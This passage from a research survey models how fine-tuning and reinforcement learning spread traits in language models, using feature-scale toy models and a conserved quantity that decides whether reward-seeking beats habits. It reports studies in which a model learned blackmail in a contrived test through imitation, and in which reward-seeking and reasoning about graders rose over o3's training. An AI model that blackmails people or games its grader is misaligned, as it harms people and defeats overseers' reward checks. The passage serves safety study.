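Training the medical output to 3 with gradient descent gives g = 0.9 and m = 0.3. The output for other requests rises to 2.7, so the bad advice spreads almost completely. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 3, fits equally well but needs a weight change more than three times as long.

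Shrinking the first unit's response to 1 and raising the second's to 3 does not change the model's outputs, because both outgoing weights are still zero. But training now gives g = 0.3 and m = 0.9, and the output for other requests rises only to 0.3. The sizes of the existing features determine how far the new behaviour spreads, as in the theory of feature reuse. The example suggests that which solutions are "efficient" depends on the feature scales left by pretraining, and that a rescaling that leaves a model's outputs unchanged could still affect how it generalises after further training. This remains a conjecture for language models.

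Filtering the training data may not stop such transfer. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini picks up from supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. These traits included confusion about the current date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the data left both traits in place, but keeping those same prompts and having a different teacher answer them removed both. Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the remaining data carried the traits.

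This result weakens any safety argument that relies on a data-dependent conserved quantity. Such an argument requires that the fine-tuning gradients have no component that affects the protected behaviour. A developer cannot establish this by reading the data and seeing nothing related to that behaviour.

### Prediction from training pressure

Another way to study fine-tuning is to look at which behaviours the training rewards, without considering the geometry of the weights. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Debates about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework's measurements offer a common way to test competing arguments.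 The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

The Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues apply to traits, belongs to the same family. In a toy policy with a finite list of actions, they rewarded only a hidden quality of each action and made an unrewarded trait correlate with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The trait could not change if no action displayed it.

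That last case resembles a zero unit in a network because selection has nothing to act on. But selection can amplify a rare trait. If the trait appears in one answer in a million and each training step makes such answers 10% more likely, it appears in more than 1% of answers after 100 steps.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents another toy model of when reward-seeking beats habits that earn reward without the model thinking about reward. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be for it to win. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

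A simpler model gives such a line exactly, and it contains a conserved quantity. Suppose there are K environments, each with its own habit, which starts with probability q. Reward-seeking starts with probability p and works in all of them. Both earn full reward, all other actions earn none, and a softmax turns a score for each action into probabilities. Let z_R be the score for reward-seeking, shared by all environments, and z_H the score for the habit in each. Gradient flow on the expected reward raises z_H in proportion to the habit's current probability, and z_R in proportion to K times the current probability of reward-seeking. It follows that

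e^(−z_R) − K·e^(−z_H)

stays constant. If it is negative, which means that K·p is larger than q, reward-seeking takes over completely. If it is positive, the habits do. With q = 20% and p = 1%, reward-seeking wins when there are more than 20 environments.

Here a conserved quantity does determine which goal training produces. Unlike an imbalance, it depends on the rewards as well as the architecture. If one strategy earned slightly more than the other, the quantity would change during training, and a strategy that started behind could overtake the other. The result also depends on the starting probabilities, which in a language model come from earlier training. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, illustrates this dependence with a toy model in which strategies that are common early on become more common.

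The evidence from large models is consistent with these ideas but does not test them separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* proposes that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of the rise in reward-seeking over o3's training run. Earlier research found that reasoning about graders also increased over that run. But a single run cannot separate the effect of more varied tasks from the effect of more training.

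Training pressure has an advantage over the usual conserved quantities because it concerns behaviour directly. But a Price-type equation describes only one step at a time. Forecasting a long run also requires knowing how the correlation between trait and reward will change, which depends on the weights.

Simple extrapolation may sometimes replace part of training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined how reinforcement learning changes the weight matrices of eight models under seven algorithms. The largest rank-one component of each change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, and it grew along a nearly straight path. Extending this path from early checkpoints made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the performance.

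This regularity concerns reasoning ability, not safety, and it does not come from a known symmetry. Although the main component of the update follows a nearly straight path, a small remaining part could still enter the sensitive directions, so the bending that Springer and colleagues describe is still possible. Measuring the main component's path and the bending in the same run would show whether changes that affect safety are as predictable as those that improve reasoning.
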